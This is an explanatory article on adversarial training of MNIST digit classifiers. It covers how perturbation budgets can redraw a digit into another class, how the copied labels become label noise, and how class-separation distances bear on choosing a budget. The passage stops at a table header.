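# Adversarial perturbations that change the true class of a digit: label noise in adversarial training on MNIST

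## Background: MNIST, adversarial training and the true class of a perturbed digit

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image to make the classifier perform as badly as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered image paired with the original's label. The method rests on the assumption that the alteration is too small to change what the image shows. This assumption sometimes fails on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for this work since at least 2014. The alterations researchers commonly permit are large enough to turn some 3s into something most people read as an 8, and the classifier then receives an image of an 8 with the label 3. Wrong labels in training data are called label noise. Here, unusually, the training procedure itself creates the noise from correctly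 labelled data.

### The images and their pixel scale

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each shows one digit from 0 to 9 in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels (784 in total). Researchers usually rescale the pixel values to run from 0 (the black background) to 1 (the white of a pen stroke). *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average MNIST image more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

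An attack on such an image has a perturbation budget, ε, which limits the size of the change it may make under a stated measure. The usual measure on MNIST is the largest change to any single pixel. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only brighten and a white one can only darken.

| Budget ε | A black pixel (0) can rise to | A white pixel (1) can fall to | Lowest contrast an attack can leave |
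|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attack able to change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can erase the digit by turning the whole image a uniform grey.

A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can redraw a digit even though no pixel can go all the way from black to white, because people can see a stroke that is only grey. To make a 3 into an 8, an attack has to close the two openings on the left. With a budget of 0.4, it can paint the missing strokes at 0.4 and fade the existing ones to 0.6, so that both look a similar grey against the black background. With 0.3, the new strokes reach only 0.3 against old ones at 0.7, and the result is less convincing. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity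 to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had people label altered digits and found that both budgets can change the digit people see, and that 0.4 does so more often.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of 784 changes that an attack adds to the pixels. Three measures of its size recur in the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i\neq 0$$

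The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm) is the number of pixels changed. If an attack changes each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.3, the change measures 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. A perturbation budget is therefore meaningful only for a specified norm. On MNIST, "ε = 0.3" without a stated norm nearly always refers to ℓ∞.

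None of the three by itself guarantees that a perturbed digit keeps its true class. Mądry and colleagues show digits perturbed within an ℓ2 distance of 4, equivalent to flipping sixteen pixels from black to white, and remark that people would misread them too.

### Adversarial training and the label it copies

Let x be a training image, y its label, θ the parameters of the classifier, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the label. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote the adversarial version as a min-max problem:

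$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part maximizes the loss over all perturbations within the budget. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make this worst loss small. The formula is attractive because a solution guarantees that, if the worst loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

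For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

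$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. Although the procedure's name includes "descent", it increases the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. They then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

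The weak point of adversarial training is that the image changes from x to x + δ while the label y stays the same. In the inner problem, y determines what counts as a high loss, and in the outer problem, it is the answer the classifier must learn to give. No one looks at the perturbed image to decide what it shows, so it has an inherited label, copied from the original image.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, in which the learning program asks a person to label new examples. In adversarial training, a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person. The practice has not changed much. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) perturbed MNIST images with PGD at 0.3 and trained on the original labels.

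The method works very well when judged by those labels. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. A network of the same design without adversarial training fell to 6.4% under just the single-step attack. The 89.3% is a robust accuracy, the share of perturbed images for which the network's answer matches the label of the original image, so evaluation copies the original label to the perturbed image, as training does.

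### Where the budget of 0.3 comes from

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and did not explain why they chose it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a rough argument for a similar limit, 0.25, in a footnote. They reasoned that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can read the resulting images without difficulty. This seems fair for their perturbations, which came from a single gradient step, but the argument does not address perturbations designed to redraw the digit.

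The limit of 0.3 then became common through repeated use. The public *mnist challenge* invited attacks on a trained network and allowed them to change each pixel by at most 0.3. *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is a typical later example, with tests at 0.3 and 0.4.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* suggests why classifiers can withstand such a large budget on this dataset. If every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 before classification, a change of at most 0.3 can flip only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 6% of pixels did. A standard network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative version of the single-step attack.

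Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used the same rounding classifier as a warning in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, because it erases faint grey strokes that people can easily see. A high score at 0.3 therefore depends a good deal on MNIST's near-binary pixels, and it is poor evidence that people would still read the digits the same way.

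The problem also affects MNIST more than other datasets because the perturbation budget is larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 0.03, and reached only 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Tramèr and colleagues explained in 2020 that they chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to withstand sizeable perturbations.

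### The true class, and the distance to another digit

Only human judgement can determine whether a handwritten digit is labelled wrongly. Tramèr and colleagues formalise this judgement as a labelling oracle, O, which assigns every possible image either one of the ten digits or a "garbage class", written ⊥, for images that nobody can label as a digit. A year earlier, Jacobsen and colleagues had used an oracle without the garbage class, which must assign a digit to every image, even a smear or static.

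No known function gives the true class of every image, so in practice a panel of people labels the images instead. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed when at least 70% of their labellers agreed on the same new digit. By this standard, the true class of an image is the digit that at least 70% of the panel sees. The choice of threshold affects how ambiguous images are classified. For example, if half the panel reads a 3 and the other half an 8, the image has no true class at 70%, even though everyone saw a digit.

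With the oracle in place, the class-change distance of an image x with label y is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it a different digit:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

The class-change distance ε*(x) depends on the norm. It excludes the garbage class, so a perturbation smaller than ε*(x) may make a 3 illegible. Because ε*(x) is a minimum over all perturbations, a single redrawn digit gives only an upper bound on it. For example, Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so the ℓ0 class-change distance of that 3 is at most 20.

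With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, an attack can set each pixel to either 0.4 or 0.6, whatever its original value. It can therefore erase the old digit and draw a new one at a contrast of 0.2. If people can read a digit at that contrast, ε*(x) is at most 0.6 for every digit in MNIST.

### Four cases for one digit 3

Rauter and colleagues illustrate two ways a classifier can go wrong with a handwritten 3 and two altered copies. People still see a 3 in the first copy, but the classifier predicts 5. They see an 8 in the second, but the classifier still predicts 3. There are four combinations of whether the digit people see changes and whether the prediction changes, including those in which the classifier is not at fault.

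| | The prediction stays 3 | The prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People still see a 3** (class-preserving perturbation) | Correct prediction. The inherited label is right. | Sensitivity-based adversarial example, for instance a prediction of 5. The inherited label is right. |
| **People now see an 8** (class-changing perturbation) | Invariance-based adversarial example. The inherited label is wrong. | Correct if the new prediction is 8, otherwise an error. The inherited label is wrong either way. |

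In most of the literature, "adversarial example" means a sensitivity-based adversarial example, in which the classifier misclassifies a perturbed image whose label is still correct. Adversarial training is meant to correct such mistakes. If the classifier predicts 5 for a perturbed 3, training pushes the prediction back towards 3, the digit people see.

The redrawn 8 still has the label 3, which is wrong whatever the classifier predicts. If the classifier predicts 8, as a person would, training penalises the prediction and robust accuracy counts it as an error. Training treats a prediction of 3 as correct because it matches the label.

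Published definitions differ on this last case. Tramèr and colleagues define a sensitivity-based adversarial example by two conditions, that the prediction changes and that the perturbation stays within the budget. They assume that the true class stays the same, but don't make this a condition. Under these two conditions alone, the redrawn 8 is an adversarial example even if the classifier correctly reads it as an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues, and later Rauter and colleagues, explicitly require the true class to stay the same. This stricter definition is more useful for MNIST, where the assumption fails.

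For invariance-based examples, Tramèr and colleagues require that the new true class be an actual digit and that the perturbation stay within the budget. Without a size limit, the attack would be trivial, because any real 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would qualify as an attack on a 3.

The table does not cover a copy of the same 3 that has been blurred or greyed out until nobody can read it. The inherited label no longer describes the image, but no other digit would describe it better, so the label cannot be corrected. Training on this copy with the label 3 teaches the classifier to be confident about an unreadable image.

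### Why one budget does not fit every change

Choosing a budget is not simple, because ε*(x) varies from digit to digit and, even for a single image, does not cleanly separate harmless changes from harmful ones. The following changes to a 3 show the second problem.

| Change to the 3 | People see | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves 0.2 towards grey | 3 | 0.2 | about 5.6 | about 784 |
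| Twenty well-chosen pixels change | 5 | at most 1 | at most 4.5 | 20 |
| Grey strokes close the left side, with no pixel changing by more than 0.4 | 8 | 0.4 | varies | varies |

In ℓ∞, the 8 is closer to the original than the 3 with a white speck in its corner is. A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 excludes such specks, so the classifier never trains on them, and a budget large enough to include them would also include the 8. Distances in ℓ2 and ℓ0 misorder a different pair. In both, the slightly faded 3 is further from the original than the 5 is, even though nobody would misread the faded 3.

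Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument. Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people assign to another class, and suppose that a third image lies further from x but still belongs to the same class as x. A classifier trained with a budget ε below ε*(x) may still misclassify the third image. A classifier trained successfully with a budget above ε*(x) wrongly gives the nearest image of the other class the same label as x. When the norm orders the images this way, no value of ε avoids both errors.

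The distance also differs from one digit to the next. A 3 whose ends almost touch the middle needs very little ink to become an 8, while a wide-open 3 needs more. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius for the whole dataset.

An ideal measure of distance would solve this problem by placing every image of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any image of another digit. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits perfectly. With the measure, one could keep a single example of each digit and correctly classify any new image by its nearest example, so adversarial training would be unnecessary. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides the measure: distance 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others.

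The proof concerns a perfect measure and does not rule out a cautious budget. If ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every training image, no perturbed image shows a digit other than the one on its label, although some may be illegible. However, the classifier then trains against fewer of the harmless changes it should withstand. A separate budget for each image would include more of these changes, since the wide-open 3 could have a larger budget than the nearly closed 3. The white speck, at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, would still fall outside both budgets.

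## How a copied label becomes a wrong label

If the budget is larger than ε*(x), some perturbation within it turns the image x into another digit, but training may never produce that perturbation. The attack tries to increase the current classifier's loss and uses no information about what people see, so it may produce a redrawn digit, a speckled one or an illegible one. The number of wrong labels therefore depends on the attack and the classifier as well as on the budget.

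### One digit 3 through a training step

When the ends of a 3 nearly touch its middle, brightening the black pixels in the two gaps on the left makes it look more like an 8. A classifier that already recognizes ordinary digits well then gives 3 a lower probability, which raises the loss. With a budget of 0.4, PGD therefore brightens these pixels a little at every step, until the gaps hold grey strokes with a brightness of up to 0.4. A person now sees an 8, but the training program pairs the image with the label 3.

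The classifier computes a score $z_j$ for each digit j and converts the ten scores into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1. With the usual loss, $L=-\log p_y$, the loss responds to each score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}p_j-1 & \text{if } j=y\\ p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training moves the scores the opposite way, raising the label's score in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowering each other digit's score in proportion to that digit's probability. Suppose the classifier gives the redrawn image a probability of 0.70 of being an 8, 0.25 of being a 3, and 0.05 of being any other digit.

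| Label used in training | Score for 3 | Score for 8 | Other scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the inherited label | up 0.75 | down 0.70 | down 0.05 |
| 8, the digit people see | down 0.25 | up 0.30 | down 0.05 |

The inherited label reverses the correction for both digits that matter. It also makes the correction larger, because the classifier's prediction was fairly accurate. If the classifier had instead given 3 a probability of 95%, the upward correction would have been only 0.05, and its mistake would have barely changed.

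Training averages these corrections over a batch of images, so a few redrawn digits don't determine the result, but they have a larger effect than their share of the batch. Suppose 2 digits in a batch of 100 are like this one, and the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.9 on each of the other 98. The 98 correct labels contribute 9.8 to the upward corrections and the two wrong ones contribute 1.5, so 2% of the images supply about 13% of the total.

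### Digits that divide people

Many perturbations only partly turn one digit into another. The new strokes may be so faint that some people read a 3 and others an 8. By the 70% standard, such an image often has no true class. Training with the label 3 still pushes the model's probability for 3 towards 1, as it would for a clear 3.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, give an example from CIFAR-10 in which a photograph of a frog looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255 (about 0.06) but keeps the training label "frog". They blame such conflicts for a loss of accuracy at large perturbation bounds. When they doubled the bound from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of PGD training on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, and three other training methods lost between 5 and 9 percentage points. These losses don't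 show how much of the harm came from the labels, because a larger bound makes the task harder even if every label is right.

### Why the wrong labels are not random

The chance that an inherited label is wrong depends on the image, and the wrong label is always the original digit. In the standard model of random label noise, every image has the same chance of receiving a wrong label, and that label can be any class. A perturbation is more likely to change the true class of a nearly closed 3 than of a wide-open one, and more likely to turn it into an 8 than a 7. The perturbed image also changes whenever the classifier does, so the same original may yield a readable 3 in one pass through the data and an 8 in a later one.

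Redrawn digits should probably become more common as training succeeds. Meaningless speckles can fool a barely trained network, so the attack can reach a high loss without changing the digit's shape. Once training has removed this weakness, changing the strokes is the main way left to raise the loss.

Experience with colour images supports this. Addepalli and colleagues report that large-budget attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that resemble another class. Their training method uses such attacks to generate images that people would read differently. They found PGD unsuitable for generating images that keep their class. The strongest of those came from attacks that use no gradients, such as Square, which searches at random. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore produce very different numbers of wrong labels.

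The evidence on MNIST suggests the opposite. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest perturbations that changed the predictions of the network Mądry and colleagues had trained. The resulting images made little or no sense to people. The network also classified some unrecognisable images as digits with high certainty.

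The near-binary pixels may explain the difference. Adversarial training may lead the network to learn something like the rounding step in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which gives similar robustness at 0.3. A stroke painted at 0.3 would barely affect such a network, and its gradients would stop guiding the attack towards painting one. Class-changing images would then become rarer as training succeeds. But training uses images from PGD, which continues past the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and often uses the whole budget. It is therefore unclear whether redrawn digits become more common or rarer on MNIST.

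Neither of these studies counts the class-changing images in real MNIST training batches, which would show how often copied labels are wrong. Addepalli and colleagues say that labelling perturbed images is expensive and that nobody can do it while a network trains, so their method uses the network's own prediction instead. People have labelled digits altered by attacks designed to change their true class, but the rates of class change from those attacks don't apply to ordinary PGD. One pass through MNIST creates 60,000 perturbed images, so a rate of 1% would mean 600 wrong labels per pass.

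### Label noise as a mismatch between distributions

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, tried to prove that copied labels must create noise. They did not count changed digits. Instead they gave each image x a true label distribution, P(Y|x), which can be, for example, 90% "3" and 10% "8". The label that the dataset supplies, Ỹ, has a distribution of its own. Label noise is the share of the N training examples on which the two labels differ:

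$$p_e(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\tilde y_i\neq y_i)$$

They measured the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all classes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no class in common. Their Lemma 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$p_e(D)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\big\|P(\tilde Y|x)-P(Y|x)\big\|_{TV}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}}$$

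The first term comes from a limit on how often the supplied label can match the true label. If the true label is a 3 in 60% of draws and the dataset always supplies a 3, the two can match at most 60% of the time. The square root accounts for random variation in a finite sample and is about 0.0055 for 60,000 images and γ = 0.05.

Dong and colleagues then assumed that the original dataset contains no label errors, so its true and supplied label distributions match. A perturbation changes the true distribution, but copying the label leaves the supplied one unchanged. By the lemma, the resulting mismatch implies label noise.

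The paper's example uses many identical images that all belong to one class with probability 1. The perturbation lowers the probability of that class to 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining classes. The total variation distance is then 0.1, so the lemma gives a noise rate of about 10%, although the original class is still by far the most likely one for every image.

### The theorem, and what it gives on MNIST

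In the example, the size of the change is an assumption. Theorem 4.3 is meant to derive it from the budget. For the perturbed training set D′ it states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$p_e(D')\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q(D))}{2L}-\frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}-s$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The size of the perturbation |
| q(D) | Data quality: the average probability that the true distribution of an unaltered image gives to its label |
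| L | The fastest rate at which this probability can change with distance (here L is not the loss) |
| σ_m, σ_M | The smallest and largest curvature of this probability, over all directions and all points within the budget |
| s | The allowance for chance in a finite sample, equal to the square root in Lemma 4.2 |

The proof considers a single gradient step against an ideal classifier, which outputs the true distribution. The step lowers the probability of the original class by at least ε times the slope, minus a correction for curvature. To show that the slope at x is not zero, the proof compares x with the nearest image whose label is completely certain. The slope at that image is zero because a probability cannot rise above 1. If the label of x has a probability below 1, x must be at least the shortfall divided by L away from that image, and the curvature produces a slope over that distance.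 The shortfall, averaged over the dataset, is 1 − q(D).

People almost always agree with MNIST's labels. If they agree 99.9% of the time, then 1 − q(D) is 0.001, and with ε = 0.3 the first term is 0.00015 times σ_m/L. The term s subtracts 0.0055, so σ_m/L would have to exceed about 37 to offset s alone, before any deduction for curvature.

The bound is positive only if its first term exceeds the second. Because σ_M is at least as large as σ_m, this requires L to be below 2(1 − q(D))/ε, or about 0.0067 here. But L also limits how much a perturbation can change the probability, and with L that small, a perturbation of size 0.3 changes it by no more than 0.002. The bound can therefore be positive only for digits that people read almost exactly as they did before the perturbation, which excludes a 3 that turns into an 8.

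The condition on σ_m also fails. σ_m has to be above zero in every direction, including changes to a single corner pixel. Greying a corner pixel slightly doesn't change which digit people read, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and so is the first term.

Dong and colleagues give a second theorem for attacks on a real trained classifier, but its lower bound subtracts further terms for the classifier's errors. Neither result can establish label noise on MNIST. A vacuous lower bound isn't evidence that the labels are correct, since the true noise rate may be far above it. Lemma 4.2 is still usable because it requires no assumption about curvature, only a measurement of how people read the perturbed digits.

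### Whether ambiguity is an error

The lemma and the 70% standard can produce different results for the same images. For example, a large panel might label each of four perturbed copies of a 3.

| People who see a 3 | People who see an 8 | Mismatch with the label 3 | True class at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 3 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.45 | none |
| 15% | 85% | 0.85 | 8 |

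The average mismatch is 0.35, so about 35% of the labels are noise by the lemma's measure. By the 70% standard, of every four labels, one is wrong and another belongs to an image with no true class.

It is reasonable to count the mismatch, because training on the copied label makes the classifier overconfident, even where its answer is right. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the distribution of the labels. If the second image is always labeled 3, the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 3 with certainty, although one person in ten sees an 8.

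Calling this a 10% error rate is misleading, however, because none of the images in the example from Dong and colleagues has a label that most people would reject. The 10% is the share of labels that we would expect to differ if somebody drew a new label for each image from the true distribution. A classifier that answers 3 on all of them gives the answers that adversarial training is meant to produce. Soft labels suit images that people disagree about, but an image whose digit has changed needs a different class. A single noise rate combines these two cases, so a study of MNIST should report the share of changed digits and the average mismatch separately.

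### Robust overfitting as evidence

Dong and colleagues also argued from the behaviour of trained networks. They started from robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point, further adversarial training keeps improving the network's results on perturbed training images but increases its error on perturbed test images. The table gives the error under ℓ∞ attack at the best moment of training and at the end.

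| Dataset | Budget | Lowest error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

MNIST is not among the datasets. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none did much better on its own than stopping early.

Wrong labels could make test error rise during training, because a network that memorises them gets worse on new images. To test this, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using PGD against a robust network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise when they used the unperturbed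 images, or when they replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a level they had chosen to make the test error comparable.

The Gaussian test shows that damaged images alone don't cause overfitting. It doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because adversarial perturbations, unlike random noise, also have a structure tied to the classes, which a network can learn. Nobody asked people whether the perturbed photographs had changed class or become ambiguous. A more direct test keeps the images fixed and changes only the labels, and Dong and colleagues found that replacing the copied labels with soft ones reduced robust overfitting.

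They also found that robust overfitting weakened at small perturbation budgets and in training sets of clear, typical images, as their account predicts. On MNIST, the large budgets would increase robust overfitting, while the clear digits would reduce it.

A more serious difficulty is that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is already strong at 8/255, a perturbation size that Addepalli and colleagues regard as imperceptible and as leaving the human label unchanged. If they are right, the mismatch can't be between the copied label and what people see. Dong and colleagues reply in effect that even a slight distortion counts as a mismatch, but they estimate the true distribution from a trained network's predictions, so their label noise on CIFAR-10 is only loosely connected to human judgement.

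There are other explanations for robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorisation of labels that give one class a probability of 1. This fits well with ambiguous images, but doesn't require any digit to have changed class. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) considers, among other possibilities, that overfitting comes from images whose loss is too small for the strength of the attack. A 3 redrawn as an 8 probably wouldn't be one of these images, because a classifier that correctly classifies it as an 8 has a high loss under the label 3.

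### Memorised random labels on a toy MNIST

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary label noise directly on digits. They made 4,000 training images from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, by adding Gaussian noise. They then flipped the labels of a random fraction, trained a small network without adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD at 64/255 (about 0.25).

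With weak pixel noise, the images of each digit were so alike that the network could not distinguish and memorise the mislabelled ones, and its error under attack stayed low. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, the network could recognise individual images and learned every label, including the wrong ones. Over a range of label-noise rates, it still made almost no mistakes on unaltered test images, but its error under attack rose sharply. The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST dataset with random labels.

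The network's internal representation of the toy images suggests why. Most successful attacks on a 0 ended close to training images of a 0 that were mislabelled as 1. Once the network has memorised such an image, it classifies a small region surrounded by 0s as 1, and an attack only has to move a nearby 0 into that region. These regions appeared late in training: by step 20 the network had learned the correctly labelled images but not the wrong labels, and far fewer attacks succeeded than at step 160.

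Adversarial training partly resists this kind of memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially, with a perturbation size of 0.3. The normally trained network learned every label, while the adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels. They present this as a sign that robust training ignores label noise, but the effect was modest. If they used all 60,000 training images, 9,000 had random labels, and the adversarially trained network still reproduced about 8,000 of them.

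Theory doesn't yet explain the size of the effect. Sanyal and colleagues proved that memorised noise causes vulnerability if the data form dense clusters, each with a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, doubted that MNIST has such clusters and proved a version that doesn't assume them. They estimated that this version would need more than 10^784 training images to explain the effect seen on MNIST with 50,000. They suspect that the way neural networks generalise makes memorised errors more harmful than the theorem requires.

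The pattern of the noise matters as well as its rate. On CIFAR-10, Paleka and Sanyal compared random wrong labels with human annotators' mistakes, both at a rate of about 9%. The network that memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, and random noise did more harm. Measuring the noise rate in adversarial training on MNIST would therefore not be enough to predict the damage.

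Inherited labels differ from random ones in where the mislabelled images lie. In the toy experiment, a 0 labelled 1 sits among ordinary 0s, where an attack can easily reach it. A 3 redrawn as an 8 with a budget of 0.4 has new strokes no brighter than 0.4, where an ordinary 8 is white. An attack on the ordinary 8 with the same budget can darken those pixels only to 0.6, so it never reaches the mislabelled image. A network that rounds every pixel to black or white can therefore fit both labels without memorising either image, answering 3 for the redrawn digit and 8 for the ordinary one. The network then gets faint 8s wrong, calling them 3s although people can read them. The wrong label could still affect ordinary 8s if the network extends the error beyond the images it trained on, but the toy experiment didn't test that.

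## Choosing a perturbation budget from the distances between digits

The most direct way to avoid wrong labels is to choose a budget too small to turn one digit into another. The right limit is the class-change distance ε*(x), but measuring it would require people to judge an enormous number of altered images. Distances between the existing MNIST images are far easier to obtain, because the images are already labeled and a computer can calculate the distances. Researchers have used them to judge which budgets are reasonable and to calculate the minimum number of errors any classifier must make.

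### Measuring class separation

Class separation, s, is the smallest distance between two images of different classes in a dataset:

$$s=\min\{\|x-x'\| : y\neq y'\}$$

Let s be the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels. To find s, a program computes the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The MNIST training set gives 60,000 of these distances, one per image, and s is the smallest. A histogram of the distances shows whether s is typical or comes from one unusual pair.

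The closest pairs are also worth checking, because an error in the dataset can produce them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that SVHN contains the same image twice with different labels, so its separation is zero. After they removed three of the 73,257 images (both copies and one very noisy image), the separation was 0.094.

For choosing a budget, the important number is half of s, because an attack can start from either image of a pair. Suppose some image z lies within ε of both x and x′. By the triangle inequality,

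$$\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|x-z\|+\|z-x'\|\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

If ε is below s/2, no such z exists for any pair with different labels. When ε reaches s/2, the midpoint of the closest such pair qualifies, because it lies exactly s/2 from each image. The midpoint is a valid image, since the average of two pixel values between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. So s/2 is the smallest budget at which attacks on two differently labelled images can produce the same image.

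### The closest pair at 0.3 and at 0.4

Yang and colleagues' exact search found an ℓ∞ separation of 0.737 between MNIST training images, so half the separation is about 0.369. In the closest pair, the pixel that differs most might be 0.1 in one image and 0.837 in the other. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can raise the darker value to 0.4 and lower the brighter one to 0.537, which leaves a gap of 0.137. With a budget of 0.4, it can raise the darker value to 0.5 and lower the brighter one to 0.437, so the two ranges overlap. No other pixel differs by more, so the ranges overlap at every pixel, and an attack on either image can reach the midpoint between them.

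Suppose the pair is a 4 and a 9. Training can present the midpoint with the label 4 when the attack starts from the 4, and with the label 9 when it starts from the 9. If both happen equally often, the classifier can do no better than give each digit a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. At least one of the two labels is wrong whatever people see in the image, and both are wrong if they see no digit. This conclusion needs no human labeller, but it doesn't give a rate of wrong labels, because it concerns only the closest pair and PGD may never produce an image in the overlap.

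At a budget of 0.3, every pair of digits from different classes stays apart, but the margin is modest. Yang and colleagues described the separation of real datasets as three to seven times the usual budget, but they took the usual budget for MNIST to be 0.1. With a budget of 0.3, the separation is about 2.5 times the budget. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, compared MNIST's half-distance of 0.369 with the common budget of 0.3 and called the half-distances of standard datasets much greater than the budgets in use. This is fair for CIFAR-10, where the half-distance is 0.106 and the budget is 0.031, but on MNIST the half-distance is only 23% larger than the budget.

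### Why a smaller sample looks safer

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reported a larger ℓ∞ separation of 0.88 on a subset of 10,000 MNIST images. Half of that is 0.44, so a budget of 0.4 would appear to keep every pair apart.

This difference is expected, because adding an image to a dataset creates new pairs and removes none, so the smallest distance can fall but not rise. A set of 10,000 digits contains roughly 45 million pairs with different labels, and the full training set contains about 1.6 billion, 36 times as many. Some of the difference may also come from cleaning, since Risse and colleagues first removed duplicates and corrupted images.

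By the same reasoning, a larger collection of handwritten digits would probably contain a pair from different classes closer than 0.737. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements could not establish anything certain about the distribution behind the data. They argued that very close pairs must at least be rare, because they found none in the test set. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.812. Half of that is 0.406, so a budget of 0.4 is only just small enough to stop two such images from meeting when both are perturbed.

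### The same calculation in ℓ2

The procedure works for any norm. In ℓ2, Risse and colleagues found a separation of 3.03 in their 10,000-image subset. The closest pair starts to conflict at half that distance, about 1.52, so a budget of 2 is well above the limit. An attack with that budget could move one of the two images about two thirds of the way to the other.

| Images compared | Norm | Smallest distance | Half | Budget | Can two attacks meet? |
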